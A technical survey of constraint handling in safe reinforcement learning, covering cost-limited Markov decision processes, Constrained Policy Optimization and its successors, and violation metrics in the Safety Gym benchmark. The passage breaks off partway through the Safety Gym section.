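# Constraint handling in safe reinforcement learning, and how violations depend on what the learner knows about cost

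## Rewards, costs, limits and what the learner can see

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can from its environment. In the most common form of safe reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a cost, a number that records unsafe events, and training must raise the reward while keeping the total cost under a limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) names robotics, autonomous driving, healthcare and the fine-tuning of language models as promising uses. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists other definitions of safety, including an agent that never enters a state people have labelled unsafe and an agent that can always return to where it has been. Most algorithms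 address the version with a cost limit. How well an algorithm keeps to the limit depends partly on its design and partly on how much information it has about the cost.

### A robot among hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI, describes a simulated robot called Car, which has two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely behind. Its task is to drive to a goal, marked by a green circle, which moves to a new random spot each time the robot reaches it. The robot receives reward for moving closer to the goal and for reaching it. The floor also has hazards, which are flat circles the robot can drive through without resistance. Each time step inside a hazard has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. The software rearranges the floor before each attempt, so memorising one safe path does not help.

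The state at each time step consists of the robot's position and speed and the locations of the goal and hazards. The robot gets this information from simulated sensors. The action is the pair of motor commands it sends at that step. A policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions. Here it is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action, and training adjusts the network's parameters. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and a rollout is the record of such an attempt.

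Most algorithms count distant rewards for less than near ones. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The quantity to maximise is then

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and E stands for the average over all the runs the policy could produce.

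The value function V(s) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it keeps following its present policy. The action-value Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent takes action a first and then returns to its policy. The advantage function is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If the robot can expect 8 from its current state, and 9 if it first turns left, then turning left has an advantage of 1. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the network's parameters so that J(π) rises fastest. Algorithms estimate it from rollouts, and a step along it makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Each of these terms has a cost version, which uses the cost cₜ in place of the reward. A positive cost advantage means that the action is expected to lead to more cost than following the present policy.

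### The constrained problem, and why a penalty is something else

The formal model behind ordinary reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds costs and limits. Its standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller that minimises one objective subject to inequality constraints on the others, with delays, losses and throughput as examples. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the reinforcement learning version, for a single cost, as

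maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ].

A policy is feasible if its expected cost, J_C(π), is at or below the cost limit d. "Constraint violation" can mean either the event of J_C(π) exceeding d or the amount by which it does. Discounting changes what d means. When γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to only 100. Ray and colleagues drop the discount in their evaluations, so their limit is an average number of unsafe steps per episode.

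A simpler method keeps the ordinary problem and subtracts the cost from the reward at a fixed rate, so that the agent maximises rₜ − λcₜ for some penalty weight λ. An invented example shows how this differs from a limit. The robot starts each episode at a fork. The short route earns a reward of 10 and passes through hazards for 40 steps, while the long route earns 6 and avoids hazards. The limit is 25, without discounting. The best feasible policy takes the short route with probability 0.625, which gives an expected cost of exactly 25 and an expected reward of 8.5. With the penalty instead of the limit, the short route is worth 10 − 40λ and the long one 6. The robot therefore always takes the short route if λ is below 0.1, at a cost of 40, and always takes the long one if λ is above 0.1, at a cost of 0. At exactly 0.1, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, including the mixtures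 that break the limit.

This is a general feature of CMDPs. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains Altman's results with a similar two-state example. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a CMDP may not, so no single reward on the same states and actions can express the same problem. When the solution has to randomise, even the correct weight leaves infinitely many policies tied. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more natural example, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in a third region between them. Tossing a fair coin between the two moves available in each state solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards can be relied on to produce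 that policy.

The difficulty also arises outside reinforcement learning. In *Position* (2025), Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien minimise cos x over 0 ≤ x ≤ π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε for some ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. If the constraint is replaced by a penalty, so that the objective is cos x + c sin x, the minimum is at x = π/2 for every c below 1, which violates the constraint. For every c above 1 it is at x = 0, which satisfies the constraint by more than necessary.

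In convex problems a suitable penalty weight does exist, but someone still has to find it. Ray and colleagues point out that no formula turns a desired level of safety into a weight before training starts. Results can also be sensitive to the weight. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, a simulated four-legged robot ignored the cost at a weight of 1 and earned no reward at a weight of 5. Ramirez and colleagues measured the search in a different setting, a neural network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero. Finding an acceptable weight took seven full training runs, where a constrained method needs one. They also seem right that limits help with accountability, because raising a limit from 25 to 40 is a visible decision, while lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning.

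A fixed weight also does not restrain the policies used during training, even if it leads to a safe policy in the end. This matters for a robot that learns in the real world, because it has to act on those earlier policies too.

Penalties can still be appropriate in some cases. Ramirez and colleagues argue against them only for non-negotiable requirements, and accept that constrained problems can be hard to solve. Another criticism applies whichever optimiser is used: somebody must still write the cost function, and an agent can fully satisfy a constraint on a badly written cost and still do harm. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs as well. That is true, but a learned cost can still be misconceived, and unlike a hand-written one, it is also uncertain.

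### Average runs, bad runs and single steps

The robot at the fork meets its limit of 25 on average, with a cost of 40 in 62.5% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Whether it counts as safe depends on whether the limit applies to the average cost or to the cost of each episode.

| What the limit applies to | Condition | The robot at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ cₜ] ≤ 25 | Passes, at exactly 25 |
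| Probability of a bad run | P(Σ cₜ > 25) ≤ 0.05 | Fails, at 0.625 |
| Average over the worst runs | Mean cost of the worst 10% of runs ≤ 25 | Fails, at 40 |
| Every run | P(Σ cₜ ≤ 25) = 1 | Fails |
| Every state | No cost in any state it visits | Fails on the short route |

A limit on the probability of a bad run is called a chance constraint, and the average over the worst runs is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Wachi and colleagues describe seven formulations, which differ in whether they apply to the total cost or to the cost at each step, and in whether they must hold on average, with high probability or with certainty. The limit on expected total cost is among the most popular, partly because it is mathematically convenient. As they explain, expected cost has the same form as expected reward, so methods based on value functions and gradients carry over unchanged.

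An expected-cost limit can still guarantee something about bad runs if it is tight enough. Any run that enters a hazard contributes at least 1 to the count of hazard steps, and therefore

P(the run enters a hazard) ≤ E[number of hazard steps].

The probability that a run touches a hazard is at most the expected count of hazard contacts. An expected count of 0.05 therefore means that at most one run in twenty touches a hazard, but an expected count of 25 gives no useful bound, since a probability cannot exceed 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this inequality to keep the probability of an unsafe run at or below δ over the T + 1 steps of an episode. It assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. The guarantee is exact without discounting. With a discount factor γ near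 1, the probability can exceed δ by an amount of order δT(1 − γ), which a stricter cost can remove.

A policy can satisfy the chance constraint and still exceed the limit on expected cost. Suppose a robot enters a hazard in one run out of a hundred, but then gets stuck there for 100 steps. Its probability of a bad run is 0.01, below the limit of 0.05, but its expected number of steps in the hazard is 1, twenty times the limit on expected cost. Enforcing a chance constraint through expected cost rules out policies like this one, so any reward they would have earned is lost.

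### What the learner knows about cost

An oracle cost is the fullest information a learner can have about cost. It is exact and comes from outside the learning process. Someone with the true cost function can look up the cost of any state, including states the robot has never entered.

When cost is fully observed, the agent receives the true cost of every step it takes. Safety Gym, the set of environments that includes the Car robot, works this way. Each call to the simulator returns the next observation, the reward and the cost. The agent still has something to learn about cost, because the limit applies to J_C(π), an average over all possible runs that it cannot determine from a single step or run.

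Suppose the robot at the fork starts taking the short route three times in four. Its expected cost is now 30, above the limit of 25. The learner checks by averaging the costs of ten episodes, all recorded perfectly. In about 22% of such batches, the average is at or below 25 and the policy looks feasible. A thousand episodes would be enough to detect the violation, but the robot would keep driving through hazards while the learner collected them.

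Before an update, the algorithm most needs to estimate the cost of the policy it is about to adopt. This is even harder, because all its rollouts come from its current policy. Achiam and colleagues describe this as the practical obstacle to enforcing a limit at each update, and their algorithm uses approximations computed from current samples. Many methods also train a cost critic, a network that predicts future cost from a given state or action, and the critic has errors of its own. The agent can know exactly how much cost it has incurred so far in the current episode. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) uses this by adding the running total to the state and penalising the reward when the total breaks the constraint. This scheme can represent expected-cost, chance and CVaR limits.

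Estimates of J_C(π) get worse when there are few rollouts or when rollouts stop before the episode ends. When a rollout stops early, the learner still sees the true cost of each recorded step, but a cost critic must estimate the rest, and any systematic error in the critic biases the estimate of J_C(π).

In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) study an agent that receives no step costs and learns only whether a run, or the opening part of one, was acceptable. If the first 20 steps pass and the first 40 fail, the violation happened from step 21 to step 40, and the agent has to work out where. It also doesn't know the cost limit. Their example is a car that leaves its lane, which may be sensible at low speed to avoid a pothole but reckless at high speed on a clear road. A person can judge such a run without being able to write down a cost function for it.

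Finally, the cost may come from a learned model, such as a network that scores the danger in camera images. The agent then gets a number at every step, just as it does with fully observed cost, and the optimiser treats the two alike. Collecting more rollouts reduces the noise from small samples, but it does not correct a model that consistently misses one kind of hazard, so the policy can appear to meet its limit throughout.

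Authors in this literature use the word "oracle" for at least three things. It can mean a comparison method that has the true cost and the limit, against which they measure a less informed learner. It can also mean the source of the labels. Low and colleagues use simulators that contain an oracle cost and generate their accept-or-reject verdicts from it, but their learner never sees the cost or the limit. In theoretical work, an oracle is often a component assumed in a proof, such as a routine that returns the expected cost of any policy, either exactly or to within a stated error. A learner that has only its own rollouts must estimate that cost, and the guarantee should account for the error in that estimate. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, bound the average constraint violation for an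 agent that cannot see the full state, and their bound accounts for the error from learning from sampled runs.

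## Constrained Policy Optimization: enforcing the limit at every update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to keep a policy within its cost limit after every training update, so that a robot's policies are acceptable during learning as well as at the end. When Achiam and colleagues published it in 2017, it was the first general-purpose method to offer a guarantee about cost at each update for neural network policies. CPO predicts the cost of each new policy from cost advantages and keeps each update small enough for the prediction to stay roughly accurate.

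### Predicting the cost of the next policy

Let π be the current policy and π′ a candidate to replace it. An identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002 gives the exact difference between their costs:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ).

Here A_C is the cost advantage under the current policy π, and the average is over the states that π′ visits and the actions it takes there, with later steps discounted. If the candidate's actions have an average cost advantage of 0.1 and γ is 0.99, its expected cost is 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 higher than the current policy's. CPO has no record of the states that π′ visits, so it uses the states in the rollouts from π and reweights each recorded action by how much more or less often π′ would choose it than π would.

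This shortcut introduces an error, because a new policy also leads to new places. A robot that steers slightly further left at each step can end up, fifty steps later, in a part of the floor that the old rollouts hardly cover. Achiam and colleagues bound this error. They measure how much two policies differ in a state by the total variation distance, D_TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. They then prove that the state distributions of the two policies differ by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average D_TV over the states that π visits. Let ε be the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the candidate's actions have in any state. It follows that

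J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) + 2γε E[ D_TV ] / (1 − γ)²,

where both averages now use states from the existing rollouts. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then lets them replace D_TV with √(D_KL/2). D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and earlier trust-region methods already used it to limit their updates. The same argument gives a lower bound on the reward of the new policy.

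### What the guarantee permits

An algorithm could require the whole right-hand side of that inequality to stay at or below d. With exact estimates and a feasible starting policy, every later policy would then meet the limit. Achiam and colleagues decided against this, because the last term is so large when γ is close to 1 that the updates might be very small. CPO leaves the term out and limits the KL divergence instead:

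maximise E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to J_C(π) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and E[ D_KL ] ≤ δ.

The second condition defines the trust region, and δ is its size. What remains of the guarantee is

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess over the limit is 0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. If each step costs 0 or 1, as it does for the Car robot, even a policy that never leaves the hazards has a discounted cost of only 100, so the guarantee excludes no policy. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller. Achiam and colleagues used cost limits between 0.1 and 10 in their experiments and set γ to 0.995, which raises the permitted excess from 140 to 563.

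This is a worst case, and in practice CPO stayed far closer to its limits. The bound accounts for the change in the states visited, but it assumes that the algorithm knows J_C(π) and the advantages exactly. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that neither CPO's bound nor their own extension of it accounts for the error from estimating these quantities from rollouts.

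### Solving for the step

A network with thousands of parameters makes even this simplified problem impractical to solve directly. Since the trust region is small, CPO approximates. Let x be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of the reward objective, b the gradient of the cost, and z = J_C(π) − d the amount by which the current policy exceeds its limit, which is negative when there is slack. CPO treats reward and cost as linear in x, and the KL divergence as quadratic:

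maximise g·x subject to z + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The matrix H describes how quickly the action probabilities change as the parameters move in each direction. The trust region is then an ellipsoid, and the cost constraint cuts it with a plane. The solution is the point in the ellipsoid, on the permitted side of the plane, that lies furthest in the direction of g.

Finding that point looks like a search over thousands of parameters, but the theory of Lagrange multipliers reduces it to a search over two numbers, η for the trust region and λ for the cost. The step is

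x = H⁻¹(g − λb) / η.

The multiplier λ is a penalty weight, like the one in the previous section, except that CPO works it out afresh at every update. With q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b, and when both constraints bind,

η = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − z²/s) ) and λ = (r + ηz) / s.

When the cost constraint does not bind, λ is 0 and CPO takes an ordinary trust-region step towards more reward. CPO approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the iterative conjugate gradient method, because inverting H would take too much computation.

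The formula for η breaks down when z²/s is larger than 2δ. If z is negative, this means that the whole trust region is on the permitted side, and CPO can ignore the cost for this update. If z is positive, no step within the trust region reaches the limit. CPO then takes a recovery step,

x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b,

which lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows and disregards the reward.

Finally, a line search shortens the proposed step until it satisfies estimates of the original, nonlinear constraints. Because these estimates come from the same rollouts as the gradients, the line search can correct errors caused by the linear approximation but not those caused by an unrepresentative sample.

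### A step with a correct cost gradient, and one with a wrong gradient

Suppose a policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix and δ is ½, so a step's length is at most 1. The reward gradient is (1, 1) and the cost gradient is (1, 0). The policy is exactly at its cost limit, so there is no slack. Without the constraint, the best step would be (0.71, 0.71), which raises the reward by 1.41 and the cost by 0.71. With the constraint, q = 2, r = 1 and s = 1, which gives η = 1 and λ = 1. The step is then (0, 1), which raises the reward by 1 and leaves the cost unchanged.

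In the same example, a fixed penalty with a weight of 0.5 gives the step (0.45, 0.89), which breaks the limit. A weight of 2 gives (−0.71, 0.71), which lowers the cost but does not increase the reward, and a weight of 5 reduces the reward. Only a weight of 1 is right here, and the right weight will change at the next update because the gradients will be different.

Now suppose the rollouts give a wrong cost gradient of (0.8, −0.6), which has the correct length but points about 37 degrees away from the true gradient. Then r = 0.2, η = 1.4 and λ = 0.2, and the step is (0.6, 0.8). Under the estimated gradient, the cost does not change, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The true cost rises by 0.6, most of the 0.71 it would have risen without the constraint. The optimiser solved its problem exactly, so the whole violation comes from the error in the estimated cost gradient.

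The same wrong gradient does much less harm in a recovery step. That step would be (−0.8, 0.6), which still lowers the true cost by 0.8, compared with 1 for the correct gradient. An estimate can therefore be accurate enough to bring a policy back towards its limit but too inaccurate to move it safely along the limit. CPO spends much of a successful training run moving the policy along the limit.

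### Cost shaping

To leave a margin for these errors, Achiam and colleagues use what they call cost shaping. They add to the cost of each step the estimated probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of further steps (5 for the simplest robot on one task, and 20 for the others). They train a small network to predict this probability and continue training it at each iteration. CPO then applies the limit d to the total shaped cost.

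The added term is a probability and cannot be negative, so any policy that keeps the expected shaped cost within the limit also keeps the true expected cost within it, even if the predictor is inaccurate. A predictor that flags too many steps as risky makes the policy give up reward unnecessarily, while the original constraint still applies if the predictor flags none. Shaping also makes the cost less sparse, because steps that lead up to a violation now have some cost.

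The appendix shows that CPO was sensitive to its cost estimates. Its advantage estimates blend recorded costs with a cost critic's predictions, using a setting between 0 and 1, where 1 relies most on the recorded costs. For the more complex robots, a setting of 1 made the cost gradient look much larger than it was, and the algorithm took unsafe steps, so Achiam and colleagues used 0.5. Overestimates are likely dangerous in part because, when a policy is above its limit, a gradient estimated at twice its true size makes half of the necessary correction look sufficient.

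### The Circle and Gather experiments

The experiments used two tasks. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running around a wide circle, with a radius of 10 or 15, but each step it spends more than 2.5 or 3 units from the centre line has a cost of 1. No walls mark the boundary. In Gather, the robot receives a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and a cost of 1 for each bomb. The three robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid with 102 state variables. Achiam and colleagues trained the point mass and the ant on both tasks, and the humanoid only on Circle.

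| Environment | Cost limit | Steps per rollout | Steps per update | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |

CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in all five environments, and almost exactly at the limit in the two with the point mass. Those two are the simplest, but they also gave the algorithm the most information about cost. An update in Point-Gather used more than 3,000 full-length rollouts, compared with about 50 in Humanoid-Circle.

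The main comparison was with primal-dual optimisation, which also uses a Lagrange multiplier but carries it over from one update to the next, raising it in proportion to the excess cost and lowering it when the cost is below the limit. Achiam and colleagues gave this method the same trust-region updates and line search as CPO, so the comparison mostly tests the effect of how the multiplier is set. Primal-dual optimisation usually met the limit by the end of training, but not throughout. In Ant-Circle, it stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the point mass safe but could greatly reduce its reward. The experiments covered only two adjustment rates for the multiplier, and later methods adjust it better.

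Constrained Policy Optimization tests fixed penalties by training policies with the shaped cost weighted by 1, 5 or 50. As the two-parameter example would suggest, the ant's behaviour changes abruptly between weights of 1 and 5, as described earlier. The test shows that behaviour is sensitive to the penalty weight, but with only three weights tried, it does not rule out that some value between 1 and 5 would have worked.

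Most of the published learning curves show the shaped cost, because that is what CPO constrained. Only Point-Gather shows the true cost throughout, since its episodes are so short that shaping was not used. When a shaped-cost curve is at the limit, the true cost was somewhat lower, by an amount that depends on the predictor. In a separate comparison that measured true cost, shaping generally improved compliance and almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, while CPO without shaping came close to meeting the constraint. All the curves are averages over seeds, so they do not show how often individual training runs exceeded the limit. On the harder tasks of the Safety Gym benchmark, CPO missed its limits more clearly.

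### Projection methods

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits the update into two stages. PCPO first takes the best trust-region step for reward, ignoring the cost, and then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the linearised cost constraint. In the two-parameter example, the first stage gives (0.71, 0.71) and the second gives (0, 0.71). The cost is unchanged, as with CPO, but the reward rises by 0.71 instead of 1. With the wrong cost gradient, the result is (0.59, 0.79), and the true cost rises by almost as much as it does under CPO.

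PCPO differs more from CPO when the current policy is already over its limit. CPO's recovery step must stay within the trust region, but PCPO's projection can go outside it and return to the estimated limit in one update, while still taking the reward into account. PCPO's worst-case bound is the same as CPO's if the policy starts within the limit, and grows with the existing violation if it starts outside.

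On Circle, Gather and two traffic-control tasks, with five runs each, PCPO averaged 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods and about 15% more reward. On Point-Circle, it accumulated 66 times less violation than CPO for the same improvement in reward. However, Yang and colleagues set the trust region to 0.0001 for every algorithm, a hundredth of the size used in the original CPO experiments. A smaller trust region slows CPO's recovery but not PCPO's projection, so the setting may account for part of that gap.

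Two other related methods compute the update differently. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), known as FOCOPS, first drops the requirement that the policy be a neural network. The best constrained policy then has an almost explicit form, in which each action's current probability is multiplied by exp((A − λA_C)/η) and rescaled. FOCOPS trains the network to imitate that policy, using ordinary gradients and no matrix H. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), or CUP, keeps PCPO's sequence of improvement and projection but predicts reward and cost using more general bounds that account for how practical algorithms estimate advantages. All three methods still estimate cost advantages from sampled rollouts.

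### Keeping the trust region inside the limit

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, give two reasons why CPO tends to oscillate around its limit and overshoot it. Its estimates of the cost advantage are noisy, and the constraint has no effect on the update until the policy is close to the boundary. Their method, C-TRPO, addresses the second problem by adding a barrier term to the KL divergence, which the trust region uses to measure distance. A policy change then counts as larger if it uses up slack, and as infinitely large if it goes past the limit, so the trust region contains only policies predicted to be safe.

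If the policy in the two-parameter example starts with a slack of 0.5, CPO takes the step (0.5, 0.87) and uses all of the slack. C-TRPO, with the recommended barrier weight of 1 and the usual quadratic approximation, takes the step (0.29, 0.87) and uses only part of it. With exact costs and a safe starting policy, an idealised C-TRPO would never break the limit. The practical version estimates both the slack and the effect of the update from samples, so it can still leave the safe region. When that happens, it minimises cost until the policy's cost falls to 80% of the limit, and only then returns to improving reward. This margin prevents it from switching back and forth at the boundary.

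Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, report results for both methods on eight tasks with a limit of 25, after 10 million training steps and averaged over five seeds:

| Task | CPO: cost | C-TRPO: cost | CPO: reward | C-TRPO: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 25.1 | 13.2 | 3106 | 3019 |
| HalfCheetah | 23.1 | 12.1 | 2824 | 2841 |
| Humanoid | 16.2 | 12.2 | 5569 | 5746 |
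| Hopper | 25.7 | 17.7 | 1696 | 1621 |
| CarButton | 33.5 | 34.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| PointGoal | 28.2 | 23.3 | 20.4 | 19.3 |
| RacecarCircle | 23.1 | 20.2 | 29.8 | 29.5 |
| PointPush | 28.9 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

CPO finished above the limit on five tasks and C-TRPO on two, with little difference in reward. Some of these excesses are tiny compared with the variation between seeds, which was 11.3 for CPO on Ant. On CarButton, C-TRPO's barrier made no difference, and both methods exceeded the limit by about a third. In their earlier paper, Milosevic and colleagues also added up the excess cost over all of training. C-TRPO's total was clearly lower than those of the other high-reward methods and similar to PCPO's. They found that C-TRPO's performance depended closely on how accurately it estimated cost advantages and values, as CPO's does.

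### A limit of zero

Some unsafe events are serious enough that no positive limit makes sense. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, December 2025) studies what happens when the limit is 0. Almost any policy early in training has some cost, so CPO and C-TRPO spend much of their time in recovery, ignoring reward. In a small example from the paper, an agent earns reward by entering a second state, where one of its two actions risks a cost. The best policy enters and chooses the other action. Recovery also makes the agent less likely to enter at all, and CPO's later updates never raise that probability again. If the agent initially enters 20% of the time, CPO can never earn more than 20% of the best safe reward.

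At each update, SB-TRPO computes the largest cost reduction available within the trust region and requires only a fixed fraction of it, 75% in the experiments. It mixes the best step for cost with the best step for reward, giving the reward step as much weight as this requirement allows, and has no separate recovery phase. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for finite problems with exact costs, the idealised update converges to the lowest achievable cost and to the highest reward among policies with that cost.

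An individual update can still reduce reward. In the two-parameter example, the mixture is (−0.75, 0.10), and the reward falls by 0.65. The guarantee that reward improves applies only when the step that reduces cost fastest does not reduce reward. On the Car Circle task, most of SB-TRPO's updates pointed towards more reward, at angles of 60 to 70 degrees to the reward gradient, while most CPO and C-TRPO updates were at about 90 degrees or more.

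These are the results on Point Goal, a navigation task with many hazards, after 20 million steps and averaged over five seeds:

| Method | Reward | Cost | Episodes with no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |
| PCPO | −1.6 | 18 | 81% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |

SB-TRPO is the only method here that earned a positive reward and also avoided all cost in more than half of its episodes. But it is less safe than CPO, and nearly a third of its episodes included a violation, a poor result for a limit that is supposed to be absolute. It did much better on easier tasks, with no cost in 99% of episodes on Car Circle. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse costs and noisy gradients from limited samples, which affect all the methods. They recommend adding other safeguards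 when a policy is deployed. They also assume that training takes place in a simulator, where violations do no harm, and so give up CPO's original aim of safe behaviour during learning.

### Limiting the probability of a bad run

All of these methods limit expected cost. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, first released in January 2026, Tangri and Calliess limit the probability that the cost of a run exceeds d. CPO can do this in principle if each run is given a new cost, 1 when its original cost exceeds d and 0 otherwise, and the expected new cost is limited to the permitted probability p. But with p = 0.02, a hundred runs contain about two violations, so the standard error of the estimated probability is about 70% of its value, and the gradient estimate is similarly unreliable.

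Tangri and Calliess use the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost instead, to which every run contributes when costs are frequent. Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability that any random quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount. It implies that a run exceeds d with probability at most p whenever μ ≤ d and

(1/p − 1) σ² ≤ (d − μ)².

For p = 0.02, the mean has to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. This condition is strict because it has to work for every possible distribution. The robot at the fork from the previous section, with its limit of 25, could take the 40-step hazardous route in 2% of episodes without breaking the chance constraint, but Cantelli's condition allows that route in only about 0.8% of episodes.

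To estimate σ, the algorithm needs the average of the squared total cost. It adds the running total y to the state and gives each step an extra cost of c² + 2yc, which is how much that step increases the square of the total when costs are undiscounted. The update is like CPO's, with one constraint for Cantelli's condition and another for the mean. If no update can satisfy both, the algorithm first brings the mean below d and then works on Cantelli's condition.

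The experiments covered three environments with 30 seeds each and p = 0.02. A seed counted as safe if its average probability of violation over the second half of training was at most 0.02.

| Environment | Cantelli CPO: safe seeds | CPO: safe seeds | Cantelli CPO: reward | CPO: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 100% | 0% | 81 | 203 |
| PointGoal | 87% | 0% | 4.0 | 12.1 |
| IcyLake | 87% | 7% | 0.67 | 0.96 |

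CPO's average probabilities of violation were 0.03, 0.06 and 0.041, or 1.5 to 3 times the permitted 0.02. Cantelli CPO's were between 0.002 and 0.016, but its reward was 30% to 67% lower than CPO's. A version of CPO that limits the CVaR was safe in as many seeds as Cantelli CPO on PointGoal, with a higher reward (6.4 against 4.0), but it was safe in only 53% of seeds on IcyLake and in none on EcoAnt.

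Cantelli CPO succeeded partly because Cantelli's condition is much stricter than the 2% limit. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, all 60 seeds ended up violating the condition, but nearly all of them still met the limit.

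## Safety Gym: the benchmark where CPO missed its limits, and how violation is measured

CPO's early success came from two tasks, Circle and Gather. In November 2019, Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a larger and harder set of environments. They used it to compare CPO with Lagrangian methods, which raise a penalty weight while the cost is above the limit and lower it while below. CPO exceeded its limit in almost every environment, while the Lagrangian methods mostly stayed within theirs. Joshua Achiam, the lead author of the CPO paper, was one of Safety Gym's three authors, so bias against CPO is unlikely to explain the result.

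### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym combines three robots with three tasks. Point has one motor for turning and one for driving. Car is the wheeled robot described earlier, and Doggo has four legs, each with two motors at the hip and one at the knee. In the Goal task, the robot moves to a series of goal positions. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit, and in Push, it pushes a box to a goal.

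Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe objects, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. Researchers use the 18 environments at levels 1 and 2 to test constrained algorithms, and the nine at level 0 to check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all.

The unsafe objects include the flat hazards described earlier, fragile vases, rigid pillars and moving objects called gremlins. In Button, pressing the wrong button is also unsafe. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, so the total cost of an episode is its number of unsafe steps. Brushing a vase therefore adds the same cost as colliding with a gremlin, and doing both in the same step adds no more than doing either.

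Safety Gym defines the costs, and the user sets the limit. Ray and colleagues chose a limit of 25 for every environment. Since episodes last 1,000 steps, a policy may act unsafely 2.5% of the time. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment. Each update used 30 episodes for Point and Car, and 60 for Doggo.

### Return, cost, cost rate and violation

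Ray and colleagues measure three quantities, all without discounting:

episodic return: J_r = E[ Σ rₜ ]

episodic cost: J_c = E[ Σ cₜ ]

cost rate: ρ_c = (total cost during training) / (total steps during training).

Episodic return and episodic cost describe a single policy, usually the final one. The cost rate covers the whole training run, so it includes every unsafe step the robot took. With 1,000-step episodes, the average training episode meets the limit of 25 if the cost rate is at most 0.025.

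Returns and costs differ greatly between environments, so Ray and colleagues divide them by the results of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost. With an asterisk for PPO's results,

normalised return = J_r / J_r*

normalised violation = max(0, J_c − d) / (J_c* − d)

normalised cost rate = ρ_c / ρ_c*.

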